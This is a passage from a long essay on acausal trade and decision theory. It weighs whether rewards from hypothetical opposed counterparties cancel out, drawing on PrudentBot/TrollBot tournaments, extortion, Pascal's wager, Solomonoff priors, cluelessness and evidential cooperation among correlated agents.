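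At w = 0.5, the two kinds of opponent are equally common but don't cancel out. Cooperating with DefectBot earns $2.50 and defecting against it earns $2, because meeting a TrollBot's condition raises your payoff by $3 and meeting a PrudentBot's raises it by $2. In any prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets more than a mutual cooperator, so PrudentBots must always be in the majority for defecting against DefectBot to earn more. A critic who gives opposed counterparties equal weight would therefore have to recommend cooperating with DefectBot.

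So far the population has contained no DefectBots. If we add some, cooperating with DefectBot costs you $1 each time you meet one. If half of all opponents are DefectBots, 30% are TrollBots and 20% are PrudentBots, you earn $1.40 whether you cooperate with DefectBot or defect against it, even though TrollBots outnumber PrudentBots. With a few more DefectBots, defecting against them is better.

You only need an expected value for w, because each policy's average payoff is linear in w. If you think w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, you should act as if it were 0.7 and defect against DefectBot. But if you refuse to assign any probabilities to w, comparing worst cases won't help you choose, because either policy could leave you with $1.

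When counterparties reward opposite behaviour, therefore, no policy is best against all of them, though one can still be best against a given mix. *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* similarly argues that one can't call a bargaining method more effective without specifying who is on the other side.

Even the seemingly obvious choice to defect against CooperateBot depends on the mix of opponents. Suppose every opponent is either a CooperateBot or a tester, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both it and CooperateBot. If t is the share of testers, exploiting CooperateBot earns 4 − 3t on average, while cooperating with everyone earns 3. Exploitation is therefore a mistake if more than a third of opponents are testers.

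Oesterheld thinks this possibility is worth taking seriously if the opponent's author knows the research on such games. But Oesterheld guesses that in an ordinary tournament, perhaps 30% of entries would do nothing useful and very few would be sophisticated testers, so one should mostly try to exploit the weak programs. Knowing who wrote an opponent can therefore change how one should treat it, even before reading its code.

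### Would anyone write a TrollBot?

Barasz and colleagues don't expect TrollBots to arise "naturally", though they have no formal argument for this. Some of the payoffs support their expectation. A PrudentBot gets $3 from another PrudentBot and $1 from a TrollBot, while a TrollBot gets $1 from either. TrollBots don't cooperate with each other because they require the other program to cooperate with DefectBot, and TrollBots defect against it. If programs that earn more become more common, PrudentBots should replace TrollBots in a population of the two.

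This argument works only if a program's earnings determine how many copies of it there are. A rich agent in another universe may not depend on winning such games, and can reward whatever it likes. A TrollBot also need not be written out of malice. It gives up $1 whenever it cooperates and doesn't require cooperation in return, which would make sense if its author cared about DefectBot and wanted to reward others for treating it well.

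Conflicting offers can look ordinary, as when one neighbour would pay you to wear a hat and another would pay you not to. A proposal from 2024 treats such offers as bids in an auction. Each interested party offers to pay a certain amount if you take a particular action, and you compare what the different actions would bring in. The proposal excludes some actions, such as unsafe ones, however much anyone bids for them.

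In the population of PrudentBots and TrollBots, a natural way to run the auction is to add up the bids on each side. With w = 0.7, the PrudentBots' bids for defecting against DefectBot total 0.7 × $2 = $1.40 per game, and the TrollBots' bids for cooperating with it total 0.3 × $3 = $0.90. These totals differ by $0.50, as do the two policies' average payoffs.

The auction is a sensible model for conflicting offers, because it treats the conflict as a normal reason to compare them. It is less useful for finding out what the offers are, since an auctioneer hears the bids, while someone dealing with unknown agents has to guess who is bidding and how much. If the bids from B and C tie, breaking the tie requires evidence about the unknown agents, and whether such evidence could exist is a separate problem.

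### Offers and threats

The auction goes badly wrong if it accepts threats as bids. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000. If threats count as bids, Alice has bid $10,000 for the action she wants. An honest bidder would have to pay $10,000 to match this, whereas Alice loses at most $500, and nothing if Bob gives in.

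Bob can deter some threats by being known to refuse them. Suppose Alice always carries out her threat if her victim refuses. She gains $1,000 from each victim who pays and loses $500 on each who doesn't, so threatening people is profitable only if more than a third of them pay.

A policy of giving in to posited extorters is even worse. Anyone who meets every demand they can imagine becomes a target for every agent able to predict this, even without a message from the agent. Giving in doesn't bring safety either, since an extorter with the opposite demand could punish them for it.

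Refusing is also risky, because some extorters may make threats without considering whether the victim will pay. *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns that agents may deliberately make demands that don't depend on the other side's policy, expecting many others to comply. Suppose Bob has probability a of meeting such an extorter and probability b of meeting one who threatens only people likely to pay. Always paying costs him $1,000 × (a + b) on average and always refusing costs him $10,000 × a, so refusing is better if b is more than nine times a. Bob, too, therefore has to consider the mix of agents he might face.

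If Bob is known to refuse all trades as well as threats, people will stop offering him deals that would have benefited him. To refuse only threats, he has to be able to tell them from offers of trade. *extortion and trade negotiations* proposes comparing what happens after a refusal with a default, the outcome if the other party had made no demand. When a trade falls through, both sides are left with the default. An extorter who carries out a threat leaves the victim worse off than the default, and also gives up something to do it.

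PrudentBot and TrollBot are both making offers by this test. Defecting always earns a program $1 more than cooperating, so neither gives anything up when it withholds cooperation from programs that fail its condition.

The default is often harder to identify. *extortion and trade negotiations* describes a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them the photos for a lot of money. This is blackmail if the photographer was following them, but it is less clear if they just happened to be in the background of another picture. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* adds that without a default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, so not blowing up someone's car could count as a charitable gift.

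We have no customs or past dealings from which to infer how a posited counterparty would behave by default. If C would normally keep its 10,000 units, promising them to people who don't do X is an offer. If C would normally hand them over, but would use some of its resources to withhold them from people who do X, it is making a threat.

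## Whether unknown counterparties can be given probabilities

The cancellation argument assumes that nothing favours one possible counterparty over its opposite. Philosophers of religion have argued about a similar assumption for centuries, because Pascal's wager also depends on what an unseen being would reward.

### Pascal's wager and its rival gods

Pascal argued that wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and that nothing else at stake is infinite. Wagering for God therefore has infinite expected value for anyone whose credence in God is above zero. Diderot pointed out in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* recounts that Mackie later added the gods of the Mormons and of the worshippers of Odin, and that Cargile imagined infinitely many gods, one for each real number, who each like contemplating their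 number more than doing anything else. C most resembles Martin's "perverse master", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* describes as a god who might punish people who wager for him and reward people who don't.

Duncan considers a god who saves only sceptics. If the rewards in Pascal's wager are infinite, any nonzero credence in this god gives disbelief infinite expected value too, so belief no longer has the higher expected value. Duncan calls this the "ambitious" form of the many-gods objection and rejects it because the same arithmetic gives absurd results in much simpler choices. Suppose an urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket pays if you draw a black ball, and another pays if you draw the white one. For a prize of a million dollars, the first ticket is worth 999,999 times as much as the second. For an infinite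 prize they have the same expected value, yet nobody would be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example. If you ignore Pascal and go for a hamburger, there is still some chance that you will end up believing in God, so going for the hamburger has infinite expected value as well.

Duncan's remedy is to replace infinity with a finite number H, which can be as large as one likes. Belief in a Christian god then beats disbelief if

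p − s > f / H,

where p is one's credence in a god who saves only Christians, s is one's credence in a god who saves only sceptics, and f is roughly what a believer can expect to give up in this life. If H is large enough, the right-hand side is practically zero and the likelier god wins.

Likewise, the credence in B has to exceed the credence in C by 0.0002.

Pascal's defenders have tried several ways to justify giving some gods higher probabilities than others. Jordan would dismiss gods that no tradition supports, but no tradition supports B either. Franklin argues that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians in 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka answers that they knew about Judaism, Islam and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have thought of more. Bartha lets credences evolve over a series of decisions, raising or lowering the credence in each god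 according to how worthwhile betting on that god seemed the last time. Some assignments that are stable under this process support Pascal. But the process lets a god's rewards affect how likely one thinks that god is to exist, which seems a strange way to judge whether it does.

Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. They think "absolutely perfect" is a simpler description of a god than any that leaves the god's particular tastes unspecified. The appeal to simplicity is the most promising reply for someone considering B and C, because they can compare simplicity without observing anything.

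Duncan ends up defending a "modest" form of the objection. Scripture is some evidence for a god who saves only Christians. But a god who provides too little evidence and then rewards people for believing anyway seems morally worse than one who rewards people for respecting the lack of evidence, and so seems less likely to exist. Duncan thinks both gods are extremely unlikely, so any difference between their probabilities must be tiny, and people can't weigh scripture against morality precisely enough to detect it. He concludes that nobody can tell which god is more likely, not that the two are equally likely.

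### Does ignorance mean even odds?

The critic who wants B and C to cancel exactly needs a stronger assumption, the principle of indifference, which says to spread credence evenly when nothing favours any option. Pascal seems to use it when he treats God's existence like the toss of a coin. Hacking called the resulting probability of one half "a monstrous premiss". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with a lottery. You will either win or not win, but it would be absurd to give each outcome a probability of one half.

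We can divide up the possibilities in the lottery because we know how many tickets there are, but we don't know how to divide them up for unknown agents. Suppose our total credence in agents who would repay either X or not-X is 0.002. Dividing it equally between the two kinds gives 0.001 each, and X is worth −1. But there might be two kinds of agent who reward not-X, some because they hate apples and others because they want to protect the soil. B's kind then gets a third of the 0.002, and X is worth 3.33 − 6.67 − 1 = −4.33. If instead there are two motives for rewarding X and one for rewarding not-X, X is worth 6.67 − 3.33 − 1 = 2.33. So whether equal division favors X depends on how we sort the agents into kinds, even though we know no more about them in one case than in another.

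A critic could answer that there is one natural division, which pairs every agent with its opposite, or dual. This is tidier than counting motives, but pairing agents one to one doesn't establish that they are equally likely. If there are infinitely many possible agents of each kind, one can also match every agent who rewards X with two different agents who reward not-X and leave nobody out, just as one can match 1 with 1 and 2, 2 with 3 and 4, and so on. Some agents must also be less likely than others, because if every agent on an infinite list had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1.

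Even when equal credences are reasonable, they may not be stable. Suppose a magician's coin has either two heads or two tails, and you think each is equally likely. Your credence that it will land heads is 0.5, the same as for an ordinary coin. After seeing it land heads once, you should be certain that it will land heads again, whereas one toss of an ordinary coin would hardly change your credence. If our credences in B and C are equal only because we know nothing about them, the first clue could change them a great deal.

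One can sometimes decide without any probabilities. If a magician lets you bet on heads or tails for free, and you get an extra dollar for choosing heads, you should choose heads whatever you think of the coin. With a normal prize of $1, heads pays at least $1 and tails pays at most $1. Refusing X isn't the best choice in every case like this. If B exists and C doesn't, refusing X means passing up 0.5 × 10,000 − 1 = 4,999 units on average.

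### Weighing worlds by simplicity

Solomonoff induction turns the preference for simple theories into a formula. Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s, treated each hypothesis as a computer program that produces a possible series of observations. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to no more than 1. To make a prediction, one discards every program whose output conflicts with the observations so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

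This partly supports the critic. C is B with the reward reversed, so one can describe C by describing B and adding a short instruction to swap the two acts. If the instruction takes 3 bits, C has at least an eighth of B's weight. Since one can also describe B by reversing C, C has at most eight times B's weight. So C can't be negligible if B isn't. But with a credence of 0.001 in B, X could still be worth anything from −36 to 3.4. If C's description is one bit longer than B's, for example, C is half as likely as B, and X is worth 5 − 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

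Ebtekar was working on a defence of Solomonoff induction when he raised the problem of B and C, but he didn't think Solomonoff induction helped with it. He defended the method on the grounds that it predicts better than others, and B and C live in universes we will never observe. Two sets of weights could give the same predictions about everything we will ever see and still differ on which of these agents is likelier, so good predictions give us no reason to choose one set over the other.

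Ebtekar's other doubt was about the choice of computer. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Solomonoff induction needs a reference machine, a particular universal computer on which to measure lengths. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so changing the machine lengthens a description by at most the length of the interpreter. In ordinary prediction, the choice of machine matters less as evidence comes in. Ten observations, each twice as likely on the true hypothesis as on a false one, offset a prior disadvantage of 10 bits. Unreachable worlds provide no such evidence, so the choice of machine continues to affect the probabilities assigned to them.

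A difference of ten bits, slightly more than one character of ordinary computer text, changes relative weights by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose that on one machine B is five times as likely as C, with credences of 0.001 and 0.0002. X is then worth 3. On another machine, B's description is 10 bits longer relative to C's than on the first. The odds go from 5 to 1 in B's favour to about 205 to 1 against. If the two agents still share a total credence of 0.0012, X is now worth about −6.9. Averaging over all possible machines wouldn't solve the problem, because that would require weights for the machines.

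A reader replied to Ebtekar that trade doesn't need an objective measure (a rule that assigns weights to possible worlds or to the agents in them). The reader suggested using a reference machine informed by our own physics. This would favour trade with universes fairly similar to ours, which we also know more about. If there is a true measure, we would not be trading according to it. But the reader thought that if it is too hard for a superintelligence here to find, plenty of other agents presumably can't use it either.

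I find it hard to see why this shouldn't be allowed.

An agent deciding what to do has to start from its own credences, but trade also depends on the other party's. B would presumably use a machine informed by B's physics, which would give more weight to universes like B's and less to ours. Treutlein's players had the same problem, and gained much less from trade when each type thought its own kind was the more common. We may also be unable to use our physics to distinguish B from C if both could live in a universe like ours.

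Another participant noticed that the problem can arise within our own universe, which might be infinite. If it contains infinitely many agents like B and infinitely many like C, their proportions depend on the order in which one counts them. Counting outwards from Earth is at least a natural order within a single space, but universes with no position relative to ours have no such order.

### A range instead of a number

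Some philosophers think that people with very little evidence shouldn't have a single credence, and that their state of mind is better represented by the set of all the probabilities that the evidence leaves reasonable. Suppose the credence in B is still 0.001, but the credence in C could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.002. X is then worth between 5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.5 and 5 − 10 − 1 = −6.

It is tempting to take the middle of the range, but there is more than one middle.

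| Choice of credence in C | Credence | Value of X |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.0001 | 3.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.00045 | 1.8 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.00105 | −1.25 |
| Highest | 0.002 | −6 |

With the geometric mean, an estimate that is ten times too high counts as just as bad as one that is ten times too low, which seems sensible for very small probabilities. The arithmetic mean is more familiar. The two means lead to opposite recommendations about X.

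DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, rejects this kind of averaging because it brings back the arbitrary precision that the range was supposed to avoid. By DiGiovanni's rule, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. X meets this condition against not-X if C's credence is certain to be below 0.0008. With the range in the table, neither act meets it, so the two are incomparable.

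The critic might welcome this, since trade with B and C no longer favours X, but it doesn't favour refusing X either. Suppose that, apart from B and C, X has a payoff of 1 instead of −1. Its total value then ranges from −4 to 5.5, and it is still incomparable with not-X. When B and C cancelled exactly, people could ignore them. Here, a person who takes them seriously can't say that X is better than not-X, even though X gains 1 apart from B and C.

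One response is to "bracket" the consequences we can't weigh and decide by the others. This gives a critic who doesn't use equal weights the extra rule they needed, and its advice is sensible in this case. But a defender of the rule would have to explain why we should ignore a possible 10,000 units just because we are unsure which act would bring them.

There is also an old objection to incomparability, known as the "money pump". Suppose you have 1 unit and regard keeping it as incomparable with doing X. You might agree to do X instead, and later swap X for keeping half a unit, since those are incomparable too. You have then given up half a unit for nothing. DiGiovanni (2026) replies in *Cluelessness* that this argument assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that your choice at each stage should ignore the options you have already passed up. If you reject that principle, you can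 refuse the second swap because you previously had a whole unit.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness is being unable to say which of two acts has the better expected consequences. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds. The first, which she calls simple cluelessness, arises in cases like helping someone cross the road. Helping slightly delays the traffic, which may change who meets whom, which children are born and whether one of them becomes a tyrant. But for every story in which helping leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves thinks it reasonable to let such possibilities cancel, despite the general problems with the principle of indifference.

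Cluelessness is complex when there are real reasons to expect one act to have better distant effects than another, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of a population in the long run, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Greaves doesn't think indifference helps here.

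B and C look like a simple case when the critic introduces them, because they differ only in which act they reward. Whether the case stays simple depends on what X is. If X is putting a pebble on the left side of a path and not-X is putting it on the right, it is hard to think of any reason why distant agents would prefer one side, so the critic's cancellation argument seems right in that case.

Leaving an apple somewhere is different, because an agent who wants apples left in a certain spot has to reward only the few people who leave them, while an agent who wants the spot bare would have to reward almost everybody. This is a reason to expect a smaller reward from C. But leaving the apple wastes food, so agents who dislike waste have a reason to reward not-X even if they don't care about apples in particular. Neither consideration is strong, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the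 other, much as Duncan couldn't weigh scripture against morality. For most acts that anyone would bother to perform for a distant agent, the cluelessness is probably complex.

### Agents nobody has thought of

B and C are at least agents whom someone has described. DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" for two further problems: we can conceive of many possibilities only in vague outline, and others have never occurred to us. The argument in *Cluelessness* is about impartial altruists, who want to do whatever is best for everyone, and it has three premises.

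1. To prefer one act on impartial grounds, an altruist needs a reason to expect that a better-informed and more capable version of themselves would find its total consequences better.
2. If the altruist's understanding of those consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason, and the acts are incomparable.
3. Everyone's understanding of the consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse.

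DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act on impartial grounds, although other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. *A list of resources on Cluelessness* (Buhler, 2025) collects work on these problems. It includes Buhler's own post of October 2025, in the title of which he urges people who discuss longtermism to focus on unawareness. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

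DiGiovanni rejects the most natural reply, which is that consequences we are unaware of cancel out because we don't know which way they point. They don't stay balanced, because the agents we have thought of could be evidence about the rest. Suppose you have thought of ten possible agents, and eight would reward X. Most of the agents you haven't thought of might reward X too, or you might think of agents who reward X more easily because you read stories about them or enjoy the idea of helping. To learn anything from the ten, you need to know how likely you were to think of each kind. DiGiovanni doubts that people can estimate this well enough, because their ideas depend so much on personal interests and on whom they happen to talk to.

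This makes the selection objection harder to answer. A longer list of agents helps only if one knows how the agents on it relate to those missing from it.

Critics of DiGiovanni have asked why the argument doesn't make us clueless about everything. We manage to choose a job or a route to work despite being unaware of many things. DiGiovanni replies that our understanding is too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, but that in everyday decisions we either understand how our acts produce their effects or have succeeded before in similar situations. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that it is unclear where a best guess stops being trustworthy. It was an entry in an essay competition that Tremlett and Aldred announced in *Announcing* (2026), offering up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique.

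The line may well be blurred, but posited counterparties are far past it. Nobody has checked whether an act brought a reward from an unreachable agent, so there is no record of success, and what we understand about such agents is mostly what we have stipulated. Someone could reject DiGiovanni's conclusion about charity or public policy and still accept it about B and C.

### Clueless about one's fellow cooperators

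Cluelessness also threatens the proposal to serve a compromise. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn’t make you update your cause prio*, imagines Alice, who wants to spend her career reducing suffering and has just accepted evidential cooperation in large worlds. Before she changes her plans, she needs to know what the agents correlated with her value, and in what proportions. Buhler thinks she should begin with a "no-big-deal prior", the assumption that the best way to serve the compromise is to do what she would have done anyway, and finds none of the arguments for abandoning it convincing. If Alice acts on a poor guess about the other agents' values, she is more likely to waste her efforts than to gain from trade.

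Buhler later published the piece with a warning that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views. He said he had once been keen on other speculative projects that rested on "seemingly arbitrary" guesses. The no-big-deal prior looks like another such guess, because if Alice knows almost nothing about the compromise, she doesn't know that it is close to her own values.

Defenders of ECL add that if Alice's decisions are evidence about what distant agents do in a large universe, they are evidence whether or not she thinks about those agents. She could assume that her decisions aren't correlated with theirs, because then she would at least know what to do, but that is an odd reason to believe it.

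Being fairly sceptical of acausal influence may not help her either. One commenter supposed a 90% probability that there is no acausal influence, in which case an act is worth 10²⁰. If there is such influence, the act is worth anything from −5 × 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵¹. Its overall value then ranges from about −5 × 10⁴⁹ to 10⁵⁰. A 10% credence in acausal influence is therefore enough to make the decision indeterminate, provided the acausal stakes are that much larger.

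*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) suggests that agents may be much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, Alice has less reason to worry about what strangers want, because most of the agents whose choices are correlated with hers already share her values.

### Priors that evidence cannot correct

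An arbitrary prior does the most lasting damage to an agent that follows updateless decision theory. When its act affects what happens in another possible world, the agent keeps that world's initial weight. This is why it pays in counterfactual mugging even after the coin lands tails.

This looks reasonable with a fair coin, because everyone agrees that the probability of heads was 0.5. With the same prizes, an updateless agent should pay whenever its prior probability of heads was above about 1%. But suppose the payment depends on which kinds of universe are possible, and two agents measure simplicity on different machines. The first agent gives the rewarding universe a prior probability of 10%, so a policy of paying is worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910. The second agent's odds are 10 bits lower, a factor of 1,024, so its probability is about 0.01% and the same policy is worth about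 −$99. Even if both agents later learn beyond doubt that they don't live in the rewarding universe, the first will keep paying and the second will keep refusing.

One opponent of updateless choice describes these payments as a tax to universes that we know are not ours. The opponent also asks what happens if the predictor keeps demanding more money because of the same coin toss. The agent keeps paying if its original policy covers every such demand. An agent that updates can recover from a bad prior, but an updateless agent may be stuck with the effects of its prior forever.

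The opponent advises learning first and becoming updateless later, if at all. On this view, someone who adopts the theory today should use today's beliefs as the prior and honour only the bargains that look good given those beliefs. This avoids making sacrifices for the sake of universes that past evidence has ruled out. But it can't supply the missing weights for B and C, because no evidence so far has ruled out either of them or made one likelier than the other.

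## Whether one's choice is evidence about strangers' choices

An agent who knew exactly how likely B and C are to exist would still need to know whether either responds to the agent's choice. If B will hand over its 10,000 units regardless, doing X wastes a unit, as a reader objected about the student's apple. With a credence of 0.001 in B and no C, X is worth doing only if it raises the probability that B delivers, if B exists, by more than 10 percentage points. At exactly 10 points, the expected gain is 0.001 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 1 unit, the same amount that X uses up.

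A stranger could respond to the chooser by predicting them, but agents who have never been in contact have little to base a prediction on. Armstrong writes in another LessWrong post that such agents have at most a statistical picture of how universes begin and how often life evolves, and perhaps the results of some simulations.

Resemblance is a weaker requirement, because a stranger who reasons as you do will tend to choose as you do, even if it has never imagined that you exist.

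### Ignorance of what others will choose

Oesterheld argues that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a remark by Paul Almond. The postal worker ruined the donation game by telling players what the others would do. Even good news would have ruined it, because any player who hears that all 19 others will cooperate does best by defecting. No one can get such news from an unreachable universe, so one's own choice remains evidence about what happens there.

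This helps with strangers only up to a point. Let s be the probability that a stranger decides the way you do and so makes the same choice. If it doesn't decide that way, it cooperates with some probability g whatever you do. The chance that it cooperates is then s + (1 − s) × g if you cooperate and (1 − s) × g if you defect. The difference is s, which is the responsiveness you were trying to find. It doesn't depend on g, so you don't need to know how generous strangers are when they don't think like you, but you still need some idea of s.

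Not knowing what strangers will choose preserves any evidence your own choice gives about theirs, but it doesn't create that evidence. You also need some reason to believe they think like you.

### What has to be alike

If the only agents correlated with you were near-copies, they would mostly share your goals, and there would be nothing to trade. Oesterheld doubts that the correlation is limited to near-copies, because two agents can both follow EDT while wanting completely different things and forming their beliefs in different ways.

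*Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), illustrates which differences between agents matter. Suppose one agent can press a red button and another a blue one. If the buttons do the same thing, the colour is very unlikely to affect what either agent decides. It also shouldn't matter if one is rewarded with apples and the other with money, as long as they want their rewards equally. But if pressing the button would help one agent and hurt the other, they will choose differently however similar their minds are.

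Whether your choice is evidence about someone else's also depends on the reasons behind it. In Oesterheld's example, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob then hurts his left arm, we expect him to bandage his left arm, because we understand the purpose of what Anna did and expect him to do whatever serves the same purpose. In general, if you do something only because of a certain consideration, your choice is no evidence about the choices of agents who have never heard of that consideration or don't care about it. It is therefore pointless to cooperate for superrational reasons with 19 people who are known to make fun of superrationality.

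The same principle prevents a player from exploiting the correlation to defect while others cooperate. Suppose Dennis wants everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If he adopts it, he gets evidence that Dana, a player somewhere else, is making an exception for Dana, not that others will make an exception for him.

CLR admits it is very hard to tell which features of someone's reasoning matter. Sympathy for superrationality is a small part of how a person thinks, and it may be extremely rare for two humans to be similar enough to cooperate on this basis. CLR relies on the multiverse being large enough to contain agents who are similar enough, whatever the criteria turn out to be. This makes it likely that such agents exist, but not that B, whom somebody made up, is one of them.

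*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports experiments in which language models seemed to favour copies of themselves but were responding to how far they thought the other player's policy was correlated with their own. They cooperated just as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated with theirs. Oesterheld thinks agents should behave this way. The experiments are discouraging for Hofstadter, who expected rational players to converge, because some families of models reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

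An agent can also lose out by assuming that others resemble it when they don't. Chan's *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025) studies agents whose interests partly conflict and who influence each other without communicating. Commenting on someone else's experiment, Chan observed that thinking about superrationality seems to help recent models avoid defecting against identical copies. But a model that expects *other* models to reason as it does may cooperate while they defect, and Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was vulnerable to this. Chan thinks cooperation between different models takes further and possibly quite advanced abilities.

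### A very large number of weak connections

Even if most strangers think nothing like us, there may be so many strangers that our choice is still evidence about a large number of them. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents aren't correlated with us on this question. If the remaining agents number a billion, and our cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

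Oesterheld replies that the result isn't improbable, although the argument resembles Pascal's mugging in multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, if a billion agents decide more or less independently, some will almost certainly match us.

But the reply depends on that independence. A responsiveness of 1% could mean that about one agent in a hundred reasons as we do, or that there is a 1% chance that all of them do and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of extra cooperators is 10 million in both cases, but in the second there is a 99% chance of getting none. Doubts about whether minds that evolved separately converge on similar ways of deciding, or whether this kind of evidence is a reason to act at all, apply to all billion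 agents at once. Someone whose main doubts are of this sort is again relying on a small chance of a large effect.

Weak correlations can support a general policy of helping distant agents, because a great many of them might return the favour, but they can't support a deal with a single posited counterparty such as B unless B's prize is enormous. With a responsiveness of 0.01, B adds only 0.001 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 0.1 to the value of X, a tenth of what X uses up.

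### Could cooperating make others defect?

Some agents might be less likely to cooperate if we do, which would be worse than our choice making no difference. Oesterheld finds this implausible as a general worry. Suppose you think that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered multiverse-wide cooperation go along with it, and you then learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would presumably raise your estimate a little, but if agents were negatively correlated with one another, you should lower it. A few agents somewhere must reason as we do and then do the opposite, but evolution doesn't much favor such minds, so they are probably rare.

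An agent might deliberately try to become one of these eccentrics, hoping that its defection would then be correlated with everyone else's cooperation. Oesterheld sees several problems with this plan. To do the opposite of what others do, the agent would first have to find out what they do. It would also have to cooperate whenever they defect, since an agent that always defects isn't correlated with anyone. If its choices were uncorrelated with theirs to begin with, it could defect without rebuilding itself. If they were positively correlated, its decision to rebuild itself would be evidence that the others are rebuilding themselves too.

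There is also a mathematical limit to how negative the correlations can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A always does the same as C, so three agents can't all be opposites of one another. Oesterheld states the general result in terms of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If cooperation is scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of n agents is at least −1/(4(n − 1)) and at most 1/4. With 101 agents, it lies between −0.0025 and 0.25, so an agent's covariances with the other 100 add up, on average, to between −0.25 and 25.

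As the group grows, the upper limit on the total rises and the lower limit stays the same. Oesterheld cautiously suggests that we might therefore act as if positive correlations dominate, since we have so little acausal influence if they don't. The lower limit applies to the average agent, and an individual agent could be far below the average. It also doesn't rule out a pair like B and me being opposites. But it makes it hard to believe that cooperation generally backfires.

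### Evidence that is not influence

A follower of CDT can grant all of this and be unmoved, since evidence of a good outcome does nothing to bring it about.

The usual example is medical. In Yudkowsky's version, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewing is bad news because it suggests that you have the gene, but it would be silly to refuse the gum for that reason.

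Oesterheld answers that a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, whereas the choices of two agents who run the same decision procedure need no common cause to be connected. If the procedure returns "cooperate" for one agent, it logically must return "cooperate" for the other. Oesterheld adds that even someone who reasons purely from correlations might chew. If the gene works by making people crave gum, a person who decides by studying the mortality figures learns little from their choice about whether they have the gene.

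The logical answer is convincing for copies but less so for strangers, because my choice can't determine what a different procedure returns. If I cooperate and conclude that evolved reasoners are probably more cooperative than I had thought, I have learned something about them that was already true before I decided. That is uncomfortably similar to learning about my genes. Defenders would have to argue that enough strangers share the relevant part of my decision procedure.

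CLR responds to the objection that our choices change only our predictions about distant agents, not what those agents do. It argues that in a lawful universe, flicking a light switch doesn't change what was going to happen either. On its view, in both cases we choose the action that leads us to predict the best outcome. A follower of CDT still sees a difference, because the switch causally affects the lamp, while our choice doesn't causally affect the stranger. This disagreement already arises with perfect copies, so facts about strangers in particular won't resolve it.

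### What an opposed agent would need

Suppose we do accept evidence of this kind. Oesterheld gives a simple test for whether to help another agent in a symmetrical exchange. Each of two agents can keep a benefit u or give the other a benefit b. Giving is better if

b > u / (P(C | C) − P(C | D)),

where P(C | C) is the probability that the other gives if you give, and P(C | D) is the probability that it gives if you don't. With perfect copies the denominator is 1, and it is enough for b to exceed u. If the other agent is 80% likely to match whatever you do, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and b must be at least five-thirds of u. As the connection weakens, the required benefit grows without limit.

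For an agent who doesn't reason superrationally, the denominator is zero, so no benefit is large enough. Helping such an agent might be kind, but it isn't evidence that anyone will help you, which is why Oesterheld would leave these agents out.

The critic's invented counterparties have to pass the same test. A counterparty C that rewards not-X must also be able to predict the chooser or resemble them. This rules out many inventions, including a god who only contemplates a number, an apple-hating civilisation that has never thought about other universes, and one that has thought about them but follows causal decision theory (CDT).

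The test doesn't rule out a C who reasons as well as B, because a critic can give C any ability that a defender gives B. If the test reduced the credence in both by the same factor, they would still cancel. To favour X, the test would have to exclude more agents on C's side than on B's, and there is no obvious reason why reasoning well would make an agent like apples.

However, it matters how C responds. A predictor can work out whether you will do X and reward you if you won't, whatever your motives are. An agent who only resembles you can't do this, because it doesn't know whether you are leaving apples anywhere. Your choice is evidence only of what that agent does when it faces the same kind of choice.

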